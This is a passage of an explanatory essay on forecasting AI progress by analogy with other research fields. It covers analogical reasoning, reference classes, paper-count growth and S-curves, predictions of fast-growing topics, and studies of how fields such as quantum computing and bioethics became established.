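# Forecasting AI progress by analogy with other fast-growing research fields

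## How a comparison between research fields becomes a forecast

Forecasting by analogy means predicting something from the history of something similar. Some forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) look at how another research field, such as molecular biology, grew or how fast it made discoveries, and expect AI to follow a similar course. The other field is the source field, and the thing they want to predict is the target. The target might be a score on some test by a given year, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

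In a simple case, a forecaster notes that another field advanced quickly once it had money, good tools and talented people, and concludes that AI will too, because it now has all three. Published forecasts are more complex, but some use similar reasoning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) bases a forecast about AI research on the progress of AI systems in subjects with checkable answers. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

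### The five steps of the argument

Written out in full, the simple forecast has five steps:

1. The source field had certain features, F (money, tools and talent).
2. F caused, or at least accompanied, an outcome O (rapid advance).
3. AI has F.
4. No relevant difference between AI and the source field blocks O.
5. So AI will probably show O as well.

Philosophers usually start with a simpler form of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives it two premises, that a source resembles a target in known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature or one like it, which can be false even when both premises are true. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse added two requirements, which correspond to the middle of the list above. The known similarities must be causally connected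 to the further feature, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection.

The phrase "caused, or at least accompanied" covers two very different cases. Money may have made the source field advance, or funders may have invested because they saw it was already advancing. If funders followed success, the money now going into AI is evidence of how AI has done so far, and rather weak evidence of what it will do next.

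A correlation can support a good prediction even when its cause is unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from its crooked path to its sulfurous smell, and conjectured that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attract the fluid. He could not explain why the twelve properties should accompany attraction to points, but he proposed a test. A forecaster of AGI cannot run such a test in advance, so an unexplained correlation leaves more doubt than it left Franklin.

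Differences between the fields matter as much as causes, because a difference can block the inference from one field to the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, discusses an example that compares AI with electricity. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the sector lagged initial adoption by two to four decades. AI, like electricity, has uses across the economy, so its large economic effects might also lag by decades. The review gives two reasons why AI might differ. Software can spread quickly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch), and very capable AI might help to deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure only partly answers the analogy, because it shows quick adoption, while the long delay in the factories came after adoption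 had begun.

No one has found a working rule for judging an analogy by counting its similarities and differences. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as," applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with," applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. A similarity strengthens an analogy only if it bears on the outcome being forecast. AI and molecular biology both hold annual conferences, for example, but this adds nothing to a forecast of discoveries. Identifying the relevant similarities requires knowing how both fields work.

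An analogy can suggest that a hypothesis is worth investigating, or it can help show how probable the hypothesis is. A hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, and a hollow charged shell has no electrical influence inside it. In 1769 Joseph Priestley reasoned from this similarity that electrical force might, like gravity, weaken with the square of distance. His argument made the hypothesis worth investigating but did not give it a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these two kinds of conclusion separately because translating between them is difficult. AI forecasters usually want a probability, which a single comparison seldom provides.

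### Analogies, reference classes, trends and causal models

The forecaster in the simple case looked at one source field and did not ask how many other fields had money, tools and talent but stalled anyway. Using a reference class keeps the forecast from depending on the one success that came to mind first. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the target to supply a frequency, called the base rate. If, hypothetically, forty past fields had all three features and ten of them advanced quickly within a decade, the base rate would be 25 percent.

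Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, describes an analogy as "like a reference class but with lower standards": the cases can be few and the similarities weaker. There is a rough way to tell which of the two a forecaster has. If the target differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, however many cases the list contains. (Forecasters also disagree about which cases to put in the class, and the answer can change with the choice.)

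Trend extrapolation extends AI's own past progress, so it needs no comparison with another field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts one famous success. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They had thirty years of data on an accepted scale, and their target was on the same scale. Most other early AI forecasts did poorly, possibly because they aimed at something vaguer, such as "machine intelligence."

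*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation predicts the pace of progress well on tasks that AI already does to some minimal standard, but badly on tasks that it cannot yet do at all. One piece of evidence is a table of what AI could do in 2016, published that year by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which does not include programming, mathematics or image generation. Someone who extrapolated from that table to 2025 would have predicted better versions of the 2016 systems and missed most of what AI had become.

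Erdil prefers a causal model, which means reasoning from inputs and mechanisms to results. The human brain shows that about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second are enough to run a general intelligence, and that about 10^24 operations are enough to train one over the first thirty years of life. AI developers already had that much computing power but lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that it used no more than about 10^45 operations in the search. AI researchers had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil assumes that their search is equally likely to succeed at any power of ten between the amount already used and 10^45, and that cumulative computing will grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that growth covers three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves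 this in case the model is wrong, leaving a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, but then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

Readers can challenge each number in this calculation separately, which is the great merit of a causal model. But the model still relies on analogy, because it uses the brain as a stand-in for a machine. Sarma and colleagues object that modelers who take this approach assume the link between brain-sized computing and AGI without demonstrating it. Other causal models require an estimate of how much extra progress a given increase in research effort brings, and a modeler may well take that estimate from the history of other fields. So a comparison between fields can enter a forecast openly, as the whole argument, or as one parameter in an equation.

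### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters often classify such methods as taking the inside view or the outside view, terms that come from psychology. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand, while taking the outside view means reasoning from what happened in similar cases.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he found the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write an Israeli school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he had everyone privately estimate how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also judged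 the present team to be slightly below average, yet his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

Fox's figures gave what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the forecast to make when only the category of a case is known. Details of the case then justify adjusting it up or down. Kahneman calls the accuracy of this baseline a fluke and bases his argument on the more general point that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed overoptimistic forecasts in general on the inside view, in which people treat their problem as unique, anchor on their plans, and neglect statistics on past cases.

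This support carries over only partly to an analogy between AI and one other field, even though such an analogy also looks outside the case at hand. Fox could draw on several teams that had done the same job as Kahneman's and been at the same stage, but nothing so close exists for AI. Kokotajlo complains that people now apply "outside view" to expert surveys, extrapolated trends, and even a plain reluctance to believe strange conclusions, and that all of these benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. He lists the things people call the outside view and the things they call the inside view, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines is on both lists. He proposes dropping the two terms and naming the method instead. That seems right for a comparison between fields, since readers can't tell from "outside view" whether the forecaster has one case or forty.

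### Three meanings of "fast-growing"

The simple forecast also leaves unclear what "advance quickly" and "grow fast" mean. Either phrase could refer to any of three quantities. Field size is the number of researchers, papers or dollars in a field. The rate of discovery is how quickly its researchers settle questions and move on to new ones. Capability is what the field's technology can do, measured on a stated task or scale.

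These can move separately. Imagine a field of battery research in which capability means the energy that the best battery stores per kilogram:

| | Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published in the year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Disputed questions settled in the year | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Energy stored (watt-hours per kilogram) | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In the first five years the number of papers doubles because new researchers join and publish variations on known designs. The field settles no more questions than before, and the best battery is no better. Then a new microscope arrives. Researchers now settle three times as many questions a year, but most of the answers rule materials out, so the best battery still stores 250 watt-hours. An investor who expected better batteries after hearing in year 6 that battery research was "growing explosively" would have seen no improvement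 by year 11. Conversely, a small team at one company might raise storage to 400 watt-hours while the rest of the field shrinks.

A pattern like the one in the first half of the table may hold for science as a whole. According to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, the number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. Progress is much harder to measure than papers, and a total for all of science is weak evidence about any single field. Still, the essay's claim is a reason not to infer discoveries from a publication count. A forecaster who shows that AI resembles a field whose papers multiplied has support for a forecast of AI papers, but needs to defend a further premise linking papers to capability before forecasting capability.

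A technology's effects on the economy are another separate question. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. The comparison with electricity concerns the later stages, so it doesn't help predict when AI will reach a given level of ability.

### Why forecasters look outside AI

AGI has no precedent, so nobody can forecast its arrival by averaging earlier cases. Some people conclude that comparison with other things is the only option, but the lack of precedent also makes such comparisons weaker. Kokotajlo opens his Center on Long-Term Risk essay with someone who argued that any attempt to understand an AGI "takeoff" (a rapid rise in AI's abilities once it reaches AGI) must use the outside view, because no one has ever seen one. He replied that this was exactly backwards, because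 the outside view would work far better if there were many past takeoffs to consult. Sarma and colleagues partly agree with him, calling historical analogies "of limited value" for an unprecedented event.

A better reason to look at other fields is that their histories include kinds of change missing from AI's recent record. Since 2010 the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year. A trend measured over that period reflects that growth, so it cannot show what would happen if investment stopped growing or if AI systems took over most of the research. AI has had slumps, known as AI winters, but budgets were much smaller then and the methods were different. In other fields, funders have both multiplied and cut budgets, and new instruments have arrived partway through the field's development.

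Comparison with other research fields is nevertheless not among the main methods that Sarma and colleagues review. They cover four:

- **Expert surveys.** Researchers' median date for a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.
- **Forecasting platforms and prediction markets.** On the website Metaculus the median date for a less demanding version of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
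- **Models built on computing power.** Erdil's calculation is a close relative of these.
- **Extrapolated trends.** One tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The paper classes these methods as mostly taking the inside view and puts models that work from base rates in a separate part of its appendix. Even so, some of the experts who answer surveys may well be drawing analogies with other fields, though a survey of dates does not record this. Procedures such as structured analogies make this reasoning explicit. In structured analogies, experts rate several past cases and a fixed rule turns the outcomes of those cases into a forecast.

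The review itself uses a historical comparison of spending to argue that the present boom is unlike earlier ones. It compares the more than $300 billion a year that large technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom in "expert systems," received over a decade. This comparison matches several companies with a single project, and it measures the size of the field.

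## How research fields grow in size, and what comes before the growth

Forecasters who want to know how fast a field is growing usually count its papers, because figures for researchers and funding are harder to find. Over long periods these counts often grow exponentially, meaning by roughly the same percentage each year. The growth rate then determines the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / r

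Here r is the continuous growth rate and ln 2 is about 0.693, so a field growing at 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. If g is the yearly percentage increase, the exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), but the two formulas give very different answers only when growth is fast.

### AI's growth compared with that of science

After the Second World War, the number of published scientific works grew by 5.4 percent a year, doubling about every thirteen years, according to *Open reproducible scientometric research with Alexandria3k*. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and AI patents had each doubled about every ten years over some five decades, while computing resources doubled about every two. Growth was faster than in science generally on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal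 accepts them. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, found that the number of papers there doubled every six years until 2018.

| What grew | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific publications after the Second World War | 5.4 percent | 13 years |
| AI papers over about five decades | 7 percent | 10 years |
| All papers on arXiv, to 2018 | 12 percent | 6 years |
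| AI patents since 2012 | 26 to 32 percent | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Computing resources in the United States | 41 percent | 2 years |

Over fifty years, a ten-year doubling time multiplies the yearly number of AI papers by 32, while growth of 5.4 percent multiplies all publications by about 14. AI research grew faster than science as a whole, but on this measure the difference was modest. To explain why papers grew so much more slowly than computing, Douglas and Verstyuk treat research output as a product of computing and labor in which computing has an exponent of 0.2. With labor held constant, doubling the computing multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and it takes five doublings of computing to double the output. (Whether more computing or more researchers really bring more progress is a question about returns to research effort.)

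Ten years may still seem a surprisingly long doubling time to anyone who has watched AI since 2012. Other ways of counting can give a much shorter one, and the choice of period matters a lot. Suppose a field's papers double every fifteen years for four decades and then every three years for one decade. The doubling time is three years if measured over the last decade, but about eight if measured over all fifty years. AI patents show a similar pattern. They doubled about every ten years over the whole period, but every two and a half to three years after 2012.

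A field's measured size also depends on which papers are counted as part of it. Douglas and Verstyuk counted the journal articles, conference papers and books that the database Web of Science puts in its "artificial intelligence" category. Web of Science assigns categories to whole journals and conference series, so their count leaves out a paper on reading X-rays with a neural network if it appeared in a medical journal. Searching the text of every paper for AI methods would include it, but a count made that way rises whenever researchers in other subjects take up AI, even if the number of people trying to improve AI stays the same.

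The two-year doubling time for computing also needs care, because it covers all the computers that American businesses own. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI research used a constant fraction of them, but their own evidence suggests otherwise. They found that the revenue of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, rose from 3 percent of total US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, so AI's share of the computing must have grown considerably. This fits the growth in computing used to train leading models, which has been four- to sixfold a year, or a doubling every five or six months.

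Paper counts are also a less reliable measure of a field's size now that AI systems can write papers. A count can rise because each researcher produces more, even if nobody joins the field. Some of the extra papers may contain good results that researchers would not otherwise have had time to write up, but a paper count can't separate these from padding. Counting researchers, if the figures exist, would be a better way to compare AI's recent growth with that of molecular biology in the 1960s.

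### S-curves, peaks and declines

No field can grow exponentially forever, since it would eventually need more researchers than there are people. The simplest model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N is the size of the field at time t, K is its ceiling, and m is the time when it reaches half that ceiling. Well before m, the field grows almost exactly exponentially at rate r. Absolute growth is fastest at m, then slows as the field approaches K.

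An S-curve is easy to fit to a field that has already leveled off, but hard to use for a forecast, because early data contain little information about the ceiling. For example, two fields might each publish 1,000 papers this year and have the same growth parameter, r = 0.2, but have ceilings of 10,000 and 100,000 papers a year. After five years they would publish about 2,300 and 2,700 papers a year, a difference that a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. After twenty years they would publish about 8,600 and 35,500.

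Many fields also shrink, at least relative to others. Singh and colleagues studied 1.46 million arXiv papers, which their authors had tagged with one or more of 175 fields, and fitted a curve called the Gumbel distribution to each field's share of the papers posted each year:

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−z) · e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β

The parameter α is the time of the peak, and β sets the width of the curve. Long before the peak, the last factor is close to zero and keeps the expression small. It climbs steeply as the peak approaches and then levels off near 1, after which e^(−z) produces a slow exponential decline. The curve therefore rises quickly and has a long tail, with about 63 percent of its area after the peak. A field with a small β, such as the pricing of securities, rises and falls fast, while materials science has a large β and does both slowly.

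The curve fitted well in 66 of 72 cases, but the sample included only fields that had already peaked. Singh and colleagues began with 175 fields and kept those with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on each side of it. The good fit therefore can't show that a growing field will peak. The researchers also fixed each curve's peak at the observed one before fitting, so the method can describe a completed rise and fall, but a forecaster would need to know the date of the peak in advance.

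Here, "fall" refers to a field's share of arXiv papers, which can shrink even while the field publishes more. If the number of papers a field publishes each year doubles every ten years while the number on arXiv doubles every six, then after thirty years the field publishes eight times as many papers as before, but its share has dropped by three-quarters.

Papers change as a field ages, which may be the more useful finding for a forecaster. In the earliest stage, papers had two authors on average and combined more distant subjects. By the latest stage, they averaged 4.5 authors, who were more specialized. The most cited papers tended to appear before the peak. In principle, a forecaster could therefore estimate a field's stage from its papers without waiting for the peak. However, teams have grown across science in recent decades, so part of the difference in team size may reflect when the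 papers were published rather than the age of the field.

### Predicting which topics will grow

Forecasters have had some success predicting growth in units much smaller than whole fields. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, used citations to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters, each corresponding roughly to a group of researchers working on one problem. They then tried to predict which clusters would grow exceptionally over the next three years. Murdick's organization, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, later applied the method to AI under the name "extreme growth."

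A cluster has extreme growth if its share of the world's papers rises by at least 8 percent a year. The total number of papers was rising by about 2 percent a year, so a cluster needed about 10 percent more papers annually to qualify. This 10 percent threshold comes from business analysts, who use it to identify promising markets. Klavans and colleagues measured growth from the cluster's previous peak so that a cluster could not qualify just by recovering from a bad year. The term "extreme" somewhat overstates this growth, since a cluster growing 10 percent a year takes about seven years to double, and arXiv as a whole grew faster than that before 2018.

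The forecast depends on four properties of a cluster:

- the age of its papers, with younger papers raising the score (this has the largest weight);
- how recently its share of the world's papers peaked;
- whether its papers have begun to cite newer work than they used to;
- how many of its papers appear in the 250 leading journals.

Cluster size added almost nothing to the prediction, but recent growth mattered a great deal. Among clusters with at least 20 papers that were at their highest share in 2013, 18 percent went on to grow exceptionally, compared with only 4 of the 13,150 clusters that had peaked more than five years earlier. To a large extent, the method finds topics that are already growing and predicts that they will keep growing.

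Klavans and colleagues scored the forecasts with the critical success index, a measure from meteorology. It divides the number of correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. If 100 storms occur and a forecaster issues 150 warnings, 50 of them correct, the index is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25 percent. The best forecasts of major storms three days ahead score about 25 percent, and the researchers adopted that as their standard for predicting research three years ahead.

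With all clusters included, the method fell short of 25 percent in every year. With clusters of fewer than 20 papers removed, it reached 25 percent in most years and in six of nine broad fields. Computing was among the best fields, with 43 percent of the clusters flagged in 2014 growing exceptionally by 2017. The method flagged 65 percent of all the computing clusters that grew exceptionally. Eight of its ten most confident computing forecasts were right, including the "internet of things," whose share grew by 55 percent a year. In a group of subjects that included politics, law and economics, only 20 percent of the flagged clusters grew exceptionally.

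The results for AI itself were weaker. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, combined four databases, one of them Chinese, and identified 600 active clusters made up mostly of AI papers. They forecast extreme growth for 161 of these between May 2020 and May 2023. When they tested the method on earlier periods, its score on AI clusters averaged 19 percent and ranged from 8 to 43 percent, depending on how the clustering algorithm happened to divide the papers. They attribute the lower accuracy to sparser citation links than in the single database Klavans and colleagues had used.

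Even the number of AI clusters depends heavily on the definition. In a separate analysis CSET included any cluster in which more than 10 percent of the papers were related to AI. It found 4,124 such clusters that had already grown by 8 percent a year or more, and forecast extreme growth for 597. CSET has since built a new classifier for the same task, which ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* describes as an improvement. (ETO is CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory.)

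Klavans and colleagues think these forecasts work best three to four years ahead and doubt that the method works beyond five, because researchers regroup around new problems faster than one would expect. The method can help predict whether image captioning will be a busy topic in three years. It is of little use for forecasting AI as a whole over a decade, and of no use for forecasting what captioning systems will be able to do.

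### How ten new fields became self-sustaining

The cluster forecasts start from topics that already have a steady stream of papers. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied an earlier stage, when a handful of people want to develop a technology and the field could still disappear. They looked for the year in which each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They first tried to identify this year from a graph of paper counts, but searches returned many irrelevant papers and missed early ones written before a field had settled on its vocabulary. They also found no rule based on the counts that matched what they meant by self-sustaining, so they used their judgment instead.

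In 1993, for example, a few theorists were studying quantum computers with money meant for basic physics, and Snodin and Kinniment judged that the field could not yet sustain itself. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used codes. By 1996 the US government was inviting research proposals, and experimenters had built a first quantum logic gate. Snodin and Kinniment chose 1996 as the year the field was established.

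The other nine fields were AI, fusion power, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits (engineered networks of genes), clean meat (meat grown from cells), atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom), and "strategies for engineered negligible senescence," a program for repairing the damage of aging. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining. They took 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 (clean meat) years from the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18. The two exceptions, atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-aging program, had gone 31 and 40 years without becoming established.

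The median of 18 years leaves out the two fields that had not become established. Snodin therefore also used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for cases whose outcome is still unknown. If a field is still not established after 31 years, the method counts it as taking longer than 31 years instead of discarding it. This raises the average from 23.5 years, for the eight established fields alone, to 31 years. The upper end of the estimate is fragile because it depends on clean meat, the only field known to have taken more than 26 years. That one case raises the estimated chance of establishment from 70 to 100 percent.

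The time a field takes to develop also depends on when the count starts, and a field can look quick if people first take it up late. Clean meat's count is 63 years because the Dutch inventor Willem van Eelen was already working on the idea in the 1950s, long before the necessary tissue engineering existed. Work on genetic circuits, by contrast, began only after other researchers had spent decades developing techniques for handling DNA.

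#### The factor count

Snodin and Kinniment recorded whether each of 29 conditions held in each field in each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020. One condition was "early prototypes exist." Another, "risk-tolerant funding," required more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted that the work might well fail. A field's factor count for a given year is the number of conditions that held.

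Fields with fewer than about 13 of the 29 factors were almost never self-sustaining, and those with more than about 19 almost always were, with a steep transition in between. Part of this relationship is nearly true by definition. The factors include funding, available researchers, and a group of at least five people in regular contact, and it would be hard to call a field with none of these self-sustaining.

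Forecasters need to know whether a field is about to become established, but there is less evidence on this. The data contain hundreds of years in which some field was self-sustaining but only eight in which one became so. Snodin's tentative rule is that a field is unlikely to become established in the next year if its count is below 13, and may be quite likely to if its count is above 20. The rule is less reliable for a field that has had a high count for many years without becoming established.

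#### What came first, and what proved unnecessary

Some conditions appeared much more regularly than others during the years between a field's origin and its establishment:

| Condition | Fields in which it first appeared in that period (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| Early prototypes | 8 |
| Risk-tolerant funding | 7 |
| A connected network of researchers | 7 |
| Practical designs | 7 |
| A high-profile paper | 6 |
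| A belief that the technology would have a large impact | 6 |
| Powerful people who wanted the technology | 6 |

Chance alone would rarely produce the result in the first row. A factor picked at random had about a 44 percent chance of first appearing in that period for any one field, so it had about a 0.1 percent chance of doing so for all eight. With 29 factors, the chance that at least one would do so was still only 4 percent.

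In five of the eight fields, a relevant advance in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field was established. Events in the later period followed no consistent order. Funding did not regularly come before designs and prototypes, so the data do not support a simple account in which funding comes first and produces the practical work. Funding was not sufficient either. All eight successes had it, some for more than a decade before they became established, but the two exceptions had also had it for a decade or more.

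Most fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate or international competition, and many did so without a technology that easily captures the imagination. DNA nanotechnology began with one chemist, Ned Seeman, who persisted for about twenty years before the tools were good enough for his results to attract other groups. These three conditions may still speed up a field's growth. For instance, Richard Feynman's interest probably helped quantum computing.

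All eight successful fields had prototypes and faced no opposition from mainstream scientists when they became established, while the two unsuccessful fields lacked prototypes and did face such opposition. The contrast is striking, but it rests on only two unsuccessful fields. Snodin acknowledges that he and Kinniment probably knew of both through futurist and effective-altruist circles, where unusually ambitious ideas are common. The lack of prototypes might show only that the goal was very far away. Fields that failed quietly are also hard to find, so the comparison is subject to survivorship bias, a general problem for historical comparisons.

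#### How far to trust the result

For each field, the same person decided which factors were present and in which year the field became self-sustaining (its establishment year). Several years were often plausible, and that person may have been drawn to one in which many factors appeared together. Snodin checked for this and found that the factor count fitted the establishment year suspiciously better than it fitted the years on either side. Sudden breakthroughs such as Shor's algorithm could explain some of that. He also shifted the establishment years at random by a few years and dropped three fields at a time, and the main relationship held in both tests.

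The data are also rough. The pair usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, relying mainly on Wikipedia and web searches, and often recorded "no" when they found no evidence for a factor. Fields such as fusion may score higher just because they are well documented. And because the study is observational, it can't show that creating a missing factor would help a field.

The study also leaves out the last fifty years of AI research. The project's *Overview* of its data collection lists the field as "Artificial Intelligence (to the first winter)," and the factor data stop in 1974. The study therefore covers AI only as a young academic field, which military interest and the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 helped to unite.

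### Building a field on purpose

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (last updated in 2017) covers deliberate attempts to create the conditions for growth, whereas Snodin and Kinniment recorded conditions without asking who had created them. Muehlhauser was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted lessons for the small field that studies risks from advanced AI. His main conclusion is that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centers, and that these often work.

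He studied bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that American doctors' organizations largely declined to answer. Philosophers and theologians took them up, with money from foundations and the federal government. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a bioethics institute at Georgetown in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent did, and bioethicists had written the available textbook.

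The money helped, but Muehlhauser thinks the funders "got lucky" in how much their early efforts achieved. In Europe, doctors' organizations had kept control of medical ethics, and would-be bioethicists had much less influence. If American doctors had been more interested in medical ethics, the same workshops and institutes might have produced only a minor academic specialty. Muehlhauser found that fields vary greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate work rather than outside events.

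He also describes two fields that may have stunted their own growth. Advocates of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology appealed to the public before doing much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then became opponents. This fits the finding that mainstream opposition distinguished the two unsuccessful fields from the eight successful ones. The evidence is only partly independent, though, because molecular nanotechnology is essentially an older name for atomically precise manufacturing.

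Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016 and partly because good histories were available. Historians seldom write about fellowship programs that failed, so "often work" is not a success rate. Some of his cases, such as environmentalism and the conservative legal movement, were campaigns more than research fields.

### What this can say about a field as large as AI

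AI became self-sustaining decades ago, so the 18-year median has no direct bearing on its future. The factor count isn't much use either. Most of the factors have thresholds that a large field passes easily, so AI scores near the maximum every year, whether it is growing rapidly or stagnating. For example, the threshold for risk-tolerant funding is $1 million in 1990 dollars, or about $2 million in 2021 dollars, while large technology companies have been spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, roughly 150,000 times as much.

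Snodin and Kinniment collected data on reusable spaceflight but left it out of their study because companies and agencies had developed it mostly outside universities. They might have excluded present-day AI for the same reason, since companies build the leading systems. The fields they studied are a better comparison for new specialties within AI that still depend on a few researchers and funders, as AI risk research did when Muehlhauser wrote.

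For AI research as a whole, a more relevant question is whether the field could shrink. The ten-field study records when fields became self-sustaining but not whether they remained so, and Snodin notes that AI arguably lost that status between 1960 and 2000. Publication counts may be a poor guide to such declines. The AI winters do not stand out in Douglas and Verstyuk's long-run comparison, perhaps because researchers kept publishing after funders lost interest, and perhaps because the series has only one data point per decade before 2000. Today's spending comes largely from a few companies. AI research would probably survive if several of them withdrew, but the most expensive research might not.

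Growth must slow eventually, even if funders stay enthusiastic. A field with 1 percent of the world's papers that doubled its share every three years would account for all of them in twenty years. In earlier fields, the supply of trained people limited growth well before that point. It still limits the number of AI researchers, but it limits the number of AI papers much less now that AI systems can write them. The number of papers could therefore keep growing for years after the number of researchers levels off.

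## Why some fields make discoveries quickly

A field can double its papers every few years without answering its questions any faster, so forecasting discoveries requires an explanation of what sets their pace. Three explanations are relevant to AI. The first is that researchers keep modifying their equipment, the second is that they share data and code freely and take part in scored challenges, and the third is that funders replaced the judgment of peers with a score. A forecaster has to choose among these explanations or combine them before deciding which similarities between AI and another field matter.

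### Equipment that keeps producing new phenomena

In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins asked why natural scientists discover things quickly and then agree about them, while social scientists do neither. He argued that since about the 17th century, the natural sciences have had a fast-moving research front, where people work on new and uncertain questions, and a growing body of settled results behind it.

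Collins rejected the obvious explanation for rapid discovery, that natural scientists learned to test their ideas against observation. People had done empirical research in the natural sciences long before the 17th century without rapid discovery, and social scientists now collect plenty of data but still progress more slowly. He also did not think that ideological quarrels or a neglect of scientific method explained this difference.

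The change, in his account, was that scientists acquired lineages of research technology. They altered an instrument to see what it would do, often found something nobody had seen before, and built the next instrument from the last. Alessandro Volta, for example, announced the first electric battery in 1800. Within weeks two English experimenters had used a battery to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and in 1807 Humphry Davy used larger ones to isolate sodium and potassium. Scientists made these discoveries decades before they settled whether the current came from contact between metals or from a chemical reaction.

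Scientists gain more prestige from a new discovery than from disputing the meaning of an old one, so they move on and the old result stays settled. Social scientists lack equipment that reliably produces new phenomena, so they have less reason to leave old disputes behind. Collins thought they would probably never achieve rapid discovery unless they invented such equipment, and he mentioned AI as one possible source.

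This argument compares whole periods and disciplines, which makes it hard to separate the effect of equipment from that of other changes. For example, the first scientific journals also appeared in the 17th century.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use Collins's idea to help explain why AI stagnated for its first three decades. Researchers lacked computers powerful enough to test the theories they cared about, so they worked on "toy problems," such as puzzles with disks and pegs or virtual worlds made of blocks. A method that solved a toy problem usually failed on a realistic one, because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. With few results to settle their disputes, the leading researchers formed rival schools. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," complained that they had "separate empires" and did not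 talk to each other enough.

The equipment improved greatly in the 2000s. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips, designed for video games, could train neural networks much faster. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on such chips, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters where LeNet had about 10,000. Researchers had known the basic idea for 23 years but lacked the means to exploit it. As Collins would predict, most of them soon switched to the new method.

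### Is computing power AI's research technology?

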